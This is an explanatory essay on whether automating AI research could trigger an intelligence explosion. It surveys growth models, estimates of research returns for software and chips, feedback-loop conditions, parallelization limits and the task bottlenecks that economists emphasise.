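Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which it presents as a rough research note, concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it. In the note's spreadsheet model, a software intelligence explosion takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Except under very extreme assumptions, the explosion takes more than ten months in the first case and more than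 seven in the second.

The 100-day case is closer to current practice. This answer to the objection works only while training runs can keep getting shorter without losing too much of the gain in ability. Eth and Davidson leave open whether this is possible.

### Why accelerating growth need not head for infinity

Ord turns this practical worry about training time into a general result about the generation time, the length of one trip round the feedback loop. Let Tₙ be the length of trip number n and ΔAₙ the amount of capability it adds. Ord proves that capability heads for infinity at a finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

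T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

He names the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes, because infinitely many trips have to fit into a finite time. For example, if the trips take 100 days, then 50, then 25 and so on, they all fit into 200 days. The trips have to shrink fast enough. If their lengths are 100 days divided by one, two, three and so on, they still shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, and only about 12,000 trips fit into the first 1,000 days.

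The second condition is much easier to meet, since adding the same small amount on every trip is enough. But even very large gains cannot make up for trips that don't shorten fast enough. Ord compares two loops to show this. In one, the trips shrink in proportion to 1/n and each multiplies capability (A) by 2 to the power A, but capability never reaches infinity at a finite date. In the other, each trip adds only 1/n, but capability does reach infinity at a finite date because the trips shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01.

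Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without having a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve would become infinitely high. Such growth is rare in the usual equations. Ord's example is a rate of growth proportional to A × log(A), which could arise if the number of AI researchers grew with A and each became slightly more productive as that number rose. Capability would then grow as an exponential of an exponential but stay finite at every date.

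If each trip around the feedback loop takes a fixed time, this kind of growth keeps accelerating, but capability stays finite however long the process continues. Suppose capability starts at one and each trip adds the square of its current level. The sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3.2 million, which takes 15 months if each trip takes three. Under the same rule, a continuous equation has capability reaching infinity after only three months. The equation is badly wrong here because it lets gains speed up growth before the first trip has finished.

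This result corrects a common model but does little to weaken the view that automating AI research is enough. Eth and Davidson already expect physical limits to end an explosion, and the growth in the three-month example would be fast enough to count as explosive. Ord also notes that faster research could be dangerous even if it did not keep accelerating. If AI made research a constant ten times faster, society would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

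The result makes an explosion harder to recognise. If some measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, its growth rate could keep rising by ten percentage points a month forever without the measure reaching infinity in a finite time, though people who knew only the standard equation might infer otherwise. The measure would still increase about 310-fold in the first year. Ord therefore warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we make strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

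### Whether a million researchers can work at once

In the basic equation, doubling the number of automated researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are. Another objection, which Trammell (2026) makes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, is that this cannot be true.

With lambda at 0.7, for example, a workforce about a thousand times larger would make progress 128 times faster. Another thousandfold increase would multiply the speed by 128 again, to about 16,000 times the original. A month of research would then take less than three minutes. Many experiments take longer than that to run, no matter how many researchers there are.

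Trammell's explanation starts with how ideas differ from ordinary goods. Adding an identical second factory doubles output, but adding a second research team that repeats the first team's work produces almost nothing of value. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools and methods for doing this "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's work on agent teams, in which many AI agents coordinate on one project.

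Two things limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. The first is that some computations have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they don't shorten an experiment whose steps must happen in order. The second is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and spread themselves across promising directions. Researchers also have to invent better ways of doing this.

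What follows depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual model is right.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology as a whole, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, after which progress does not keep accelerating.

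This changes what we can infer from estimates of r. In Trammell's model, a value below one still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but a value above one no longer guarantees it, because the estimates come from a time when the shortage of researchers was usually the main constraint. Ho and Whitfill make a similar point about the standard model, noting that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not produce infinite progress in five minutes.

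Trammell offers several replies to his own argument. Copies of an AI system can share code and records without years of training, so replacing people with AI might allow a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. Individual AI researchers could also become more intelligent, and unlike people, they will presumably not leave to found a rival company. Copies are currently much more alike than the members of a human team, which may slow research. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. In time, however, developers might make their AI researchers more varied in outlook than a human team.

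He expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly in any case, but he objects to how confidently people infer an explosion, and especially its date, from past growth rates. No one knows how many researchers can work on a problem before adding more stops helping. One way to find out would be to give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This experiment would separate the effect of crowding among researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find, which historical data mix together.

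### How broad a skill AI research is

AI research counts as one field because its results all go into AI systems, but the work takes many skills. Researchers choose ideas, write code, run experiments, judge the results, collect data, build test environments and decide how to divide computing power. Eth and Davidson set a high standard for a fully capable system, which must be able to replace any researcher or developer who works remotely for a leading AI company.

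AI can do some of this work well and the rest poorly. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, yet GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. As long as people must do part of the work, the loop is weaker than the equation for full automation implies.

A system that met Eth and Davidson's standard could probably do much other work in software, statistics and data analysis too, so the view is less of an exception than it first appears. It requires a machine with broad technical ability and good judgement, though not one that surpasses people at everything, as Good's definition did. Anyone who thinks these skills come only with general intelligence can agree with Eth and Davidson about the loop and still deny that a narrow AI could complete it.

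The gains from an explosion in AI research might be uneven. Chan and colleagues note that in mathematics and coding, AI can generate its own practice problems and check the answers, and that it can quickly test changes to AI systems. In biology, it may have to wait for slower and more expensive experiments. AI could therefore improve very rapidly at AI research while its knowledge of biology improved much less.

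Most narrower fields, such as Boolean satisfiability, lack the direct link from research to better AI. Boolean satisfiability has the highest estimated r in the table, 3.5. If AI did all the research on Boolean satisfiability solvers, the automated share (f) would be one, and w would have to exceed about 0.29 to meet the simple rule that f × w × r must exceed one. This means that making the solvers 10 per cent better would have to make AI almost 3 per cent better. These solvers help engineers check chip designs and software but play little part in training language models, so the real w is probably close to zero.

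Skills within AI research come closer, but their fastest feedback loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Ord points out that the possible loops vary enormously in length. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines can take decades, improving the main training run takes months, and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. An AI that only rewrote its own tools could therefore go round its loop thousands of times a day and still probably gain little.

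## The view that several technical fields must improve one another

Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of one. If the true value is slightly below one, progress in another field could determine whether an intelligence explosion occurs. Chips are the obvious candidate because AI runs on them and can help improve them.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) opened an early presentation of their work, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, by quoting a prediction that automating AI research alone would be enough, since automated AI engineers would then solve whatever stood in the way of automating everything else. In their finished paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, they examine this claim using a network of fields in which progress in one can speed up research in another, and ask how strong these connections must be for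 growth to become explosive.

### Two fields that speed each other up

The simplest network has two fields, software and chips, each with a fixed number of human researchers. If progress in a field doesn't speed up research in that same field, each field would slow down without progress in the other, because its ideas get harder to find at the rate set by its beta.

Now let each field help the other. Let a be the percentage by which software research speeds up when chips improve by one per cent, and b the percentage by which chip research speeds up when software improves by one per cent. These are the spillovers. Growth is explosive when their product is greater than the product of the two betas:

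a × b > β(software) × β(chips)

To see why, suppose both spillovers are 0.5, software has a beta of 1 and chips have a beta of 0.2. When chip performance doubles, software research becomes about 1.4 times as fast. Software can then advance by half a doubling before the growing difficulty of the research cancels this speedup. That half doubling makes chip research about 1.19 times as fast. Chip ideas get harder to find only slowly, so chips can advance by 1.25 doublings before rising difficulty cancels that speedup too. One doubling of chip performance therefore leads to 1.25 more, and growth accelerates.

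If b were 0.3 instead of 0.5, one doubling of chip performance would lead to only three quarters of another, and growth would slow down. If b were zero, there would be no feedback loop, even if better chips greatly helped software. So two fields that would each slow down alone can produce an explosion together, but only if each improves the other.

### Adding up the loops

In practice, the same AI workforce can work in many fields. Better software and better chips both provide more AI labour, and that labour can improve software, chips and much else. Each field then has its own loop through AI, whose strength is the product f × w × r from the single-field rule. Growth is explosive when the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one:

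f₁ × w₁ × r₁ + f₂ × w₂ × r₂ + f₃ × w₃ × r₃ + … > 1

Two fields with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 would therefore each fizzle out alone but accelerate together.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw models of this kind as diagrams of arrows, which makes it easier to see how strengths combine. The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its arrows, so one very weak arrow makes the whole loop weak. The strengths of separate loops are added together, so a weak loop does not cancel a strong one.

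The sum is valid only if gains made in one field produce AI that is useful in the others. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI systems might get much better at narrow tasks, such as improving their scores on AI research benchmarks, without getting better at broader work. Software progress of this kind would do little for chip research, so the two fields would be less connected than the sum implies.

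Davidson and colleagues also include a loop through the wider economy. When AI takes over some ordinary production, output rises, and companies can spend part of the extra output on more chips, which run more AI. If AI performs a share p of production tasks, this loop adds p to the sum. General technology, meaning all technology except software and chips, also contributes by raising the output that pays for the chips. It adds its own f × r divided by s, labour's share of national income. Dividing by s accounts for the extra output that pays for more machines and buildings, which raise output again.

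For software and chips, w is one, because a one per cent improvement in either provides one per cent more AI labour. The full condition can then be written as:

f(software) × r(software) + f(chips) × r(chips) + p + f(general) × r(general) / s > 1

If AI performed all production tasks, p alone would bring the sum to one, even if people still did all the research. This fits Trammell and Korinek's conclusion, in a review of growth models, that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate by itself, while automating research might not.

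### Why chips have such high returns

The values of r for chips and general technology come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it, and finds that this ratio has declined in every case it examines.

The 2017 working paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5.1 per cent a year. Research productivity also fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields and declined at more than 85 per cent of the companies in the paper's sample.

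Research productivity for chips fell by 6.8 per cent a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, but the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a beta of about 0.2, which again puts r for chips at about five. In the economy as a whole, research productivity fell about three times as fast as technology improved. Davidson and colleagues use a beta of 3.1 for the economy, which gives an r of 0.32.

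With a beta of 0.2, each doubling of chip technology takes about 15 per cent more research than the one before, while with a beta of 3.1, each doubling of general technology takes more than eight times as much as the one before.

### How much automation would be enough

For software, Davidson and colleagues use an r of about one, which is well within the range of published estimates. The condition then gives these thresholds:

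| Where AI takes over part of the work | Combined strength if AI did all of it | Share AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 1 | about 100% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| All research and production | about 7.5 | 13% |

The last row depends slightly on labour's share of income, which is set here at 60 per cent.

If AI did all software research and nothing else, software would keep improving at a constant percentage rate, and any small boost from another source would make that rate rise.

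Chip research reaches the threshold when AI does only a fifth of it. At that point, chips would keep doubling at a steady pace without the growth in human research effort that this required in the past. Growth would accelerate only if AI did more than a fifth of the work, and then slowly at first. If AI did 30 per cent of chip research and the first doubling took two years, each doubling would take about 7 per cent less time than the one before. The formula would then reach infinity after about 30 years.

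The rest of the economy matters much less. Including all other research and production lowers the threshold only from 17 to 13 per cent. By this formula, automating one per cent of chip research does as much as automating 5 per cent of production, although Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the ratio at about ten to one in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article for a wider audience. They add that automating 8 per cent of tasks everywhere would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, well before growth became explosive.

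These thresholds weaken the claim that several fields *must* improve one another. If r for software is two, automating half of software research would be enough to trigger an intelligence explosion. If r is 0.5, automating all of it would fall short, but automating 10 per cent of chip research as well could make up the difference. Software therefore needs help from other fields only if its own returns are low, and even then a modest amount of automated chip research may be enough.

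### When the explosion would come

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work everywhere else, output becomes infinite in about six years. If AI instead does 15 per cent of the work in every sector, this takes about 16 years, and at 20 per cent it takes about nine.

In the six-year case, chip research accounts for most of the amount by which the sum exceeds one. Full automation of software research contributes 1. The 5 per cent automation elsewhere adds 0.25 through chip research, 0.05 through production and about 0.03 through general technology. Without chip research, the total would be about 1.08.

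The total is about 1.33 in the six-year case and about 1.51 in the nine-year case. The total determines whether growth explodes, but the date also depends on how quickly each field is improving at the start. Software is improving very quickly, so an explosion driven mainly by software arrives sooner than one that depends more on chips and factories.

Davidson and colleagues note that if the feedback total is only slightly above the threshold of one, output might take many decades to become infinite. Growth that is "explosive" in the mathematical sense may therefore have little practical importance for a generation.

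### Where mathematics would fit

The condition can also help us think about a field such as mathematics. There appear to be no published estimates of r or w for mathematics, and there is no agreed unit for measuring mathematical knowledge, so the numbers that follow are only illustrative.

Suppose AI does all of mathematics, so f is one. Let r be 0.32, the same as for general technology, and let w be 0.1, so that ten per cent more mathematical knowledge makes AI about one per cent better. Mathematics then contributes 1 × 0.32 × 0.1, or 0.032. An explosion requires the sum across fields to be above one, which would take 32 such fields, all fully automated.

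Yet the same 0.032 would be enough to tip a system already on the borderline. If AI had automated all software research and r for software were exactly one, automating mathematics too would raise the sum to 1.032, and growth would accelerate.

However, the acceleration would be hard to notice. Once mathematics was advancing in step with software, each doubling of software would take only about 2 per cent less time than the last. Software would have to double about 30 times, becoming roughly a billion times better, before the doubling time halved. Any field with even a slight effect on AI could tip a perfectly balanced system into acceleration, so this result is little evidence that mathematics is especially important.

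For mathematics to be enough by itself, w would have to be much larger:

| r for mathematics | w needed if AI does all of it | Effect on AI of 10% more mathematical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | about 3.1 | about 34% better |
| 1 | 1 | 10% better |
| 5 | 0.2 | about 2% better |

The first row is very hard to believe because it would make mathematics more relevant to AI than AI research itself. The last row is less extreme, but it requires returns in mathematics as high as those for chips, one of the fastest-improving technologies on record.

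There is also a risk of counting the same benefit twice. If new mathematics helps AI mainly by suggesting better algorithms, the historical returns to software research already include some of its effect, because AI researchers have always been able to use mathematicians' work. Only the extra effect of much faster progress in mathematics should count separately.

### Three loops with different delays

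*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the work of improving AI differently, into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

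A companion note, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), gives a rough probability that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI and robots do all of its work:

| Loop | Main delay | Returns (r) | Chance that it accelerates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | training new models, about three months | around 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% |
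| Chip technology | changing factories and making enough new chips, many months | comfortably above 1 | about 65% |
| Chip production | building new factories, years | robustly above 1 | about 80% |

Like Davidson and colleagues, Forethought adds the values of r together when several loops operate at once. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined, and at about 90 per cent for all three loops. These figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles, and Forethought describes the note as rough research.

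If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of software and chip technology could accelerate alone would be about 83 per cent. Forethought's combined figures are lower than independence would imply because the loops could fail for the same reasons. For example, all three would be weak if more intelligence did little to speed up research.

Forethought's figure for chip technology is also less certain than the historical r of five suggests. That value compares progress with all spending on chip research, including equipment. If human thought accounts for 60 per cent of the inputs, as Forethought assumes, r for that part alone is about three. Forethought doubles this to six because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models. It then lowers the figure to about four because the easiest improvements have already been made. It lowers it by a further, unstated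 amount because some experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

These adjustments also raise the shares required in the network model, though the shares remain modest. With an r of three, AI would have to do a third of chip research alone to reach the threshold, up from 20 per cent, or a quarter of both software and chip research, up from 17 per cent.

The argument for chip production depends more on replication than on discovery. If robots can do all the work of building robots and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, so r is at least one as long as raw materials do not run short. Any improvement in the robots then raises r. Forethought compares this to human history, in which more people produced both more food and better ways of growing it. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only about 40 years to double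 from 3.2 billion.

The loops with the highest chance of accelerating also have the longest delays. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated in 2025 that it would take about a year to make as many chips as already existed, and building new factories takes years. They therefore expect the software loop to start first. They also think chip research will be harder to automate than software research, because its tasks are more varied, its experiments happen in the physical world, and much of its knowledge is unwritten and passes from experienced researchers to their apprentices.

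Chip design in the everyday sense is only a small part of this work. A system such as Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, which arranges the components on a chip, performs one task for companies like NVIDIA and does not improve ASML's machines. Covering 20 per cent of chip research would take many such systems or a much more general one.

If software falls short and take-off depends on the other loops, it could therefore begin slowly. In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider fairly plausible, neither software nor chip technology is enough, and progress at first continues at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. It speeds up only as robots expand chip production, and eventually becomes extremely fast. In another scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until chips and factories catch up.

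### What the thresholds leave out

The thresholds are less precise than they look because they depend on estimates of r that Davidson and colleagues took from studies of human research. The estimate for chips comes from several decades in which engineers fitted ever more transistors onto each chip. Nobody knows whether AI researchers would get the same returns from today's technology, or how long those returns would last. Trammell's objection about how many researchers can usefully work at once also applies here.

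The simulation also assumes that AI takes over a given share of the work all at once, and that the share then stays the same. In reality, AI would probably take over one task after another, so there would be no clear starting point from which to count six years. Growth might begin to rise earlier than in the simulation but reach the explosive stage later.

The most important simplification is that the baseline, like the single-field rule, leaves out bottlenecks. Suppose AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in a field and people do the rest. If AI labour grows a millionfold while the number of people stays the same, total research effort in the model grows sixfold, even though people do the other 87 per cent of the tasks no faster than before. This is why such a small share of automation can be enough. Davidson and colleagues accept that real bottlenecks would weaken the effect, but they find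 that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

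## The view that the work left to humans sets the pace

Many economists doubt that plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour as easily as it does in the network model. In that model, a field with only 13 per cent of its tasks automated could raise its research effort sixfold. But the field may need all of its tasks done, and extra work on one may be a poor substitute for missing work on another. If so, under a middling assumption about how poorly tasks substitute for each other, the field could never produce more than about 1.3 times what the same people would produce without AI.

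### Tasks that need each other

A chemist who can design a thousand molecules a day still has to test them. Economists call tasks like these complements, and use the elasticity of substitution, e, to measure how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. When e is zero, the tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, so extra work on one alone achieves nothing. When e is above one, enough work on one task can make up for almost any shortage of another.

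The single-field rule, f × w × r, corresponds to an e of exactly one, where each one per cent improvement in AI helps research as much as the last. If e is below one, each further one per cent helps less than the last, and eventually the pace of research depends only on the human tasks.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published an influential model of this in 2019. As Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the model divides production into many equally important tasks, with e below one. Machines or people can do some of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. When machines are plentiful, people move from the automatable tasks to the others. If the human share of tasks falls from a half to a quarter, each remaining task gets twice as many people.

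Automation therefore has its effect mainly by concentrating human effort on the tasks machines can't help with. It also spreads the machines over more tasks, which leaves fewer machines for each. The original model describes a whole economy, but the same reasoning applies to a research field.

### The ceiling on a field's output

Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in a field, in unlimited amounts, and everyone moves to the tasks that remain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that research output can then rise to at most this multiple of what people could produce alone:

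(1 − f)^(−1/(1−e))

When AI does half of the tasks in a field, each remaining task gets twice as many people, which doubles output. The abundance of AI work also partly makes up for the scarcity of human work. If e is 0.5, this doubles output again, so output can rise at most fourfold. If e is zero, the abundance of AI work adds nothing, and output can at most double.

| Share of tasks AI does | e near 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.61 | e = 0.8 |
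|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 | 32 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 366 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 134,000 | 10 billion |

Tadepalli takes his baseline value of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. He notes that other models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67. These values draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, so they are at best a rough guide to AI research.

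The ceiling is very sensitive to e because the exponent, 1/(1−e), grows without limit as e approaches one. With AI doing 90 per cent of the tasks, an e of 0.61 gives a ceiling of 366, at which a field would do a year's work every day. Raising e to 0.8 lifts the ceiling to 100,000, while keeping e at 0.61 and raising the automated share to 95 per cent lifts it only to about 2,200. A disagreement over e that would look minor in most of economics can therefore determine whether the ceiling matters.

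A fixed ceiling on research effort prevents an explosion, even if the ceiling is high. Suppose AI raises a field's research effort tenfold, and that effort then stops growing. If lambda and beta are both one in the basic equation, the technology at first improves ten times faster. Once it is ten times better, ideas are ten times harder to find, and the technology's percentage growth rate returns to its original level.

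### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

Benjamin Jones, who co-developed the 2019 model, applies the same reasoning to separate research fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he argues that how much AI can speed up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are, which e also represents.

Jones holds a field's research budget fixed and lets the field divide it between people and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. In his main example, e is 0.5, machines do half of the tasks, and they take a third of the spending. That third is roughly the share of research spending in rich countries that does not go on labour. He then works out how much faster the field would advance per dollar:

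| What changes | Speed of progress, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at all the tasks they already do | 2.25 |
| AI becomes infinitely productive at half of those tasks, and other equipment stays the same | 1.44 |
| Machines take over every human task but are no more productive than before | 2.25 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over a quarter of the human tasks | 4 |
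| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of the human tasks | 225 |

Machines, however productive, have to take over about half of the work that people now do to achieve a tenfold acceleration. If they take over 60 per cent, they need to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80 per cent about ten times is enough. Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. If more than half of a field's human tasks have to happen outside the datacentre, even an unlimited number of these geniuses would not speed it up tenfold.

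Jones suggests that a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking makes up nearly all of the work. In drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work, progress might speed up only modestly. So the work left to humans may limit progress least in the fields that AI seems likely to automate early. Those fields would advance faster, but other work would still be needed to turn their results into better AI.

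Jones's evidence for an e of about 0.5 comes largely from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The contributions were complements in every field, and the median estimate was about 0.5. But the study compared people with other people, so it does not directly measure how well AI work can replace human work.

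He also points out that his computer can do a statistical calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet our understanding of economics has not advanced nearly as much. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, has not greatly accelerated drug design as a whole either. These examples show that speeding up a narrow task does little for a field, but they are weaker evidence about e. If the calculation was 5 per cent of an economist's work, the ceiling would be only about 1.3 even at an e of 0.8.

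He also uses the example of Amdahl's law in computing, which limits how much faster a program can run when only some of its parts speed up. He treats it as a case where e is 0.5. But if the parts that take up 90 per cent of a program's running time took no time at all, the program would run ten times faster, which is the ceiling when e is zero and people can move between tasks. His examples are much stronger evidence that bottlenecks exist than they are for any particular value of e.

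### Whether computing power is the scarcer input

AI research needs few laboratories, but it does need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of computing power: running experiments, training AI systems, and running automated researchers. A shortage of computing power for any of the three could hold back the loop. Experiments are especially a problem for a software intelligence explosion, because there would be no new chips to run them on.

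If chips and thinking are complements, AI could do all of the thinking and progress would still slow down for lack of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set out how much depends on this:

- If e between computing power and labour is above one, an explosion needs only the usual condition, an r above one.
- If e is exactly one, r counts only in proportion to labour's share of research. This is the case behind the cut to a third that Ho and Whitfill considered.
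- If e is below one, an explosion happens only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then have set one off without AI, so Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

They tried to estimate e from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek) responded to changes in wages and the price of computing power between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using over one per cent more computing power per employee, e is above one.

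Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their research spending. This gives an e of 2.58, which would mean that computing power and labour can easily replace each other.

But the calculation treats a unit of computing power as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. Leading models grew enormously in that time, and some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu ran a second version that counts the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, but companies spent a growing share on them, which suggests that staff could not replace experiments. This version gives an e of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from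 zero. If e were zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

One estimate allows for a software intelligence explosion, and the other nearly rules it out. The data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which is a serious problem, especially for the second version. Some of the wage figures come from job advertisements, and the staff numbers include people who do no research.

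The first version has somewhat better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of the leading models should not have changed the estimate, and it changed the estimate a great deal. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions.

The answer may also change as AI improves. Researchers already test many ideas on small models and extrapolate. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, the chips for one large experiment can run a thousand small ones. A fixed advantage like this doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs, but if AI kept getting better at learning from small experiments, the same chips would support more and more research and would limit progress less.

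### Why some economists look to broad automation

If each field has to wait for others, automating a large part of many fields may do more than automating all of one. Jones describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each research field and slow fields hold back the economy. Better solar cells, for example, raise living standards less if everything else people need improves slowly.

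Trammell and Korinek are more certain about the effect of automating production than about the effect of automating research, because machines that build more machines raise output quickly even if nobody invents anything. Natural resources would slow this down, but not by much if they remain a small part of the economy. If 5 per cent of income goes to the owners of natural resources, fully automating production still raises the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

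Automating research alone does far less in their basic model. They use an r of about a third, which is typical of the economy as a whole. Long-run growth then rises from a third of the population growth rate to half. If population grows by one per cent a year, technology improves by 0.5 per cent a year instead of 0.33.

The years before the economy settled at that rate could be much more eventful. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers today. This computing capacity has doubled about every ten months. Faster research would also lead sooner to machines that could automate production, so research might not remain the only automated part of the economy for long.

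This argument has an important weakness when applied to AI. The estimates of r for software and chips are much higher than a third, and Trammell and Korinek accept that automated research could be explosive in these two areas. An intelligence explosion also concerns AI's capabilities, which could improve very quickly before they had much effect on economic output.

A better reason to think an intelligence explosion would require broad automation is that some knowledge comes only from practice. Trammell and Korinek suggest that further large advances in AI may need data on what people learn on the job. Automated researchers, however many and capable, might then have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce that data. The wait would slow progress in AI itself, and more computing power would not necessarily shorten it.

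Incentives could also slow research down. A company earns money from an invention only until a better one replaces it, so as inventions arrive faster, companies have less reason to fund each one. Aghion, Jones and Jones modeled a case where innovation has two stages and AI speeds up only one of them. Inventions at the other stage then become obsolete sooner, fewer companies invest in them, and growth slows. This would not deter a government or company that wanted better AI for reasons other than profit.

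Even a bounded gain can matter a great deal. Jones compares productivity growth of 1.8 per cent a year, roughly the rate since the Industrial Revolution, with growth of 2.6 per cent. If AI only raised growth to 2.6 per cent, living standards would be about 50 times today's level after 150 years.

### When the human share keeps shrinking

The ceiling stays fixed only while AI's share of the tasks stays fixed. If e is 0.5 and AI automates a tenth of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling rises by about 23 per cent a year, even though people always have some tasks left. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that this kind of automation can sustain exponential growth. When Davidson and colleagues include bottlenecks in their network model, explosive growth also depends on this kind of automation.

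Tadepalli works out how fast the human share would have to shrink in AI research, with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed. He separates two kinds of progress that the basic equation combines. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much useful work a chip produces on those tasks. The basic equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so in his model extra copies of an AI don't make up for tasks it can't do.

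An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at its own tasks, but the tasks left to people still limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both have to exceed one:

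efficiency return = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort

capability return = rate at which the human share shrinks / ((1 − e) × growth in research effort)

All of these rates are logarithmic. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. His central estimate is that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

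Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli relies on tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In the figures he uses, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work left to people.

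To allow for the uncertainty in these figures, he then drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values:

| Return | Baseline | Median of draws | 95% range | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |

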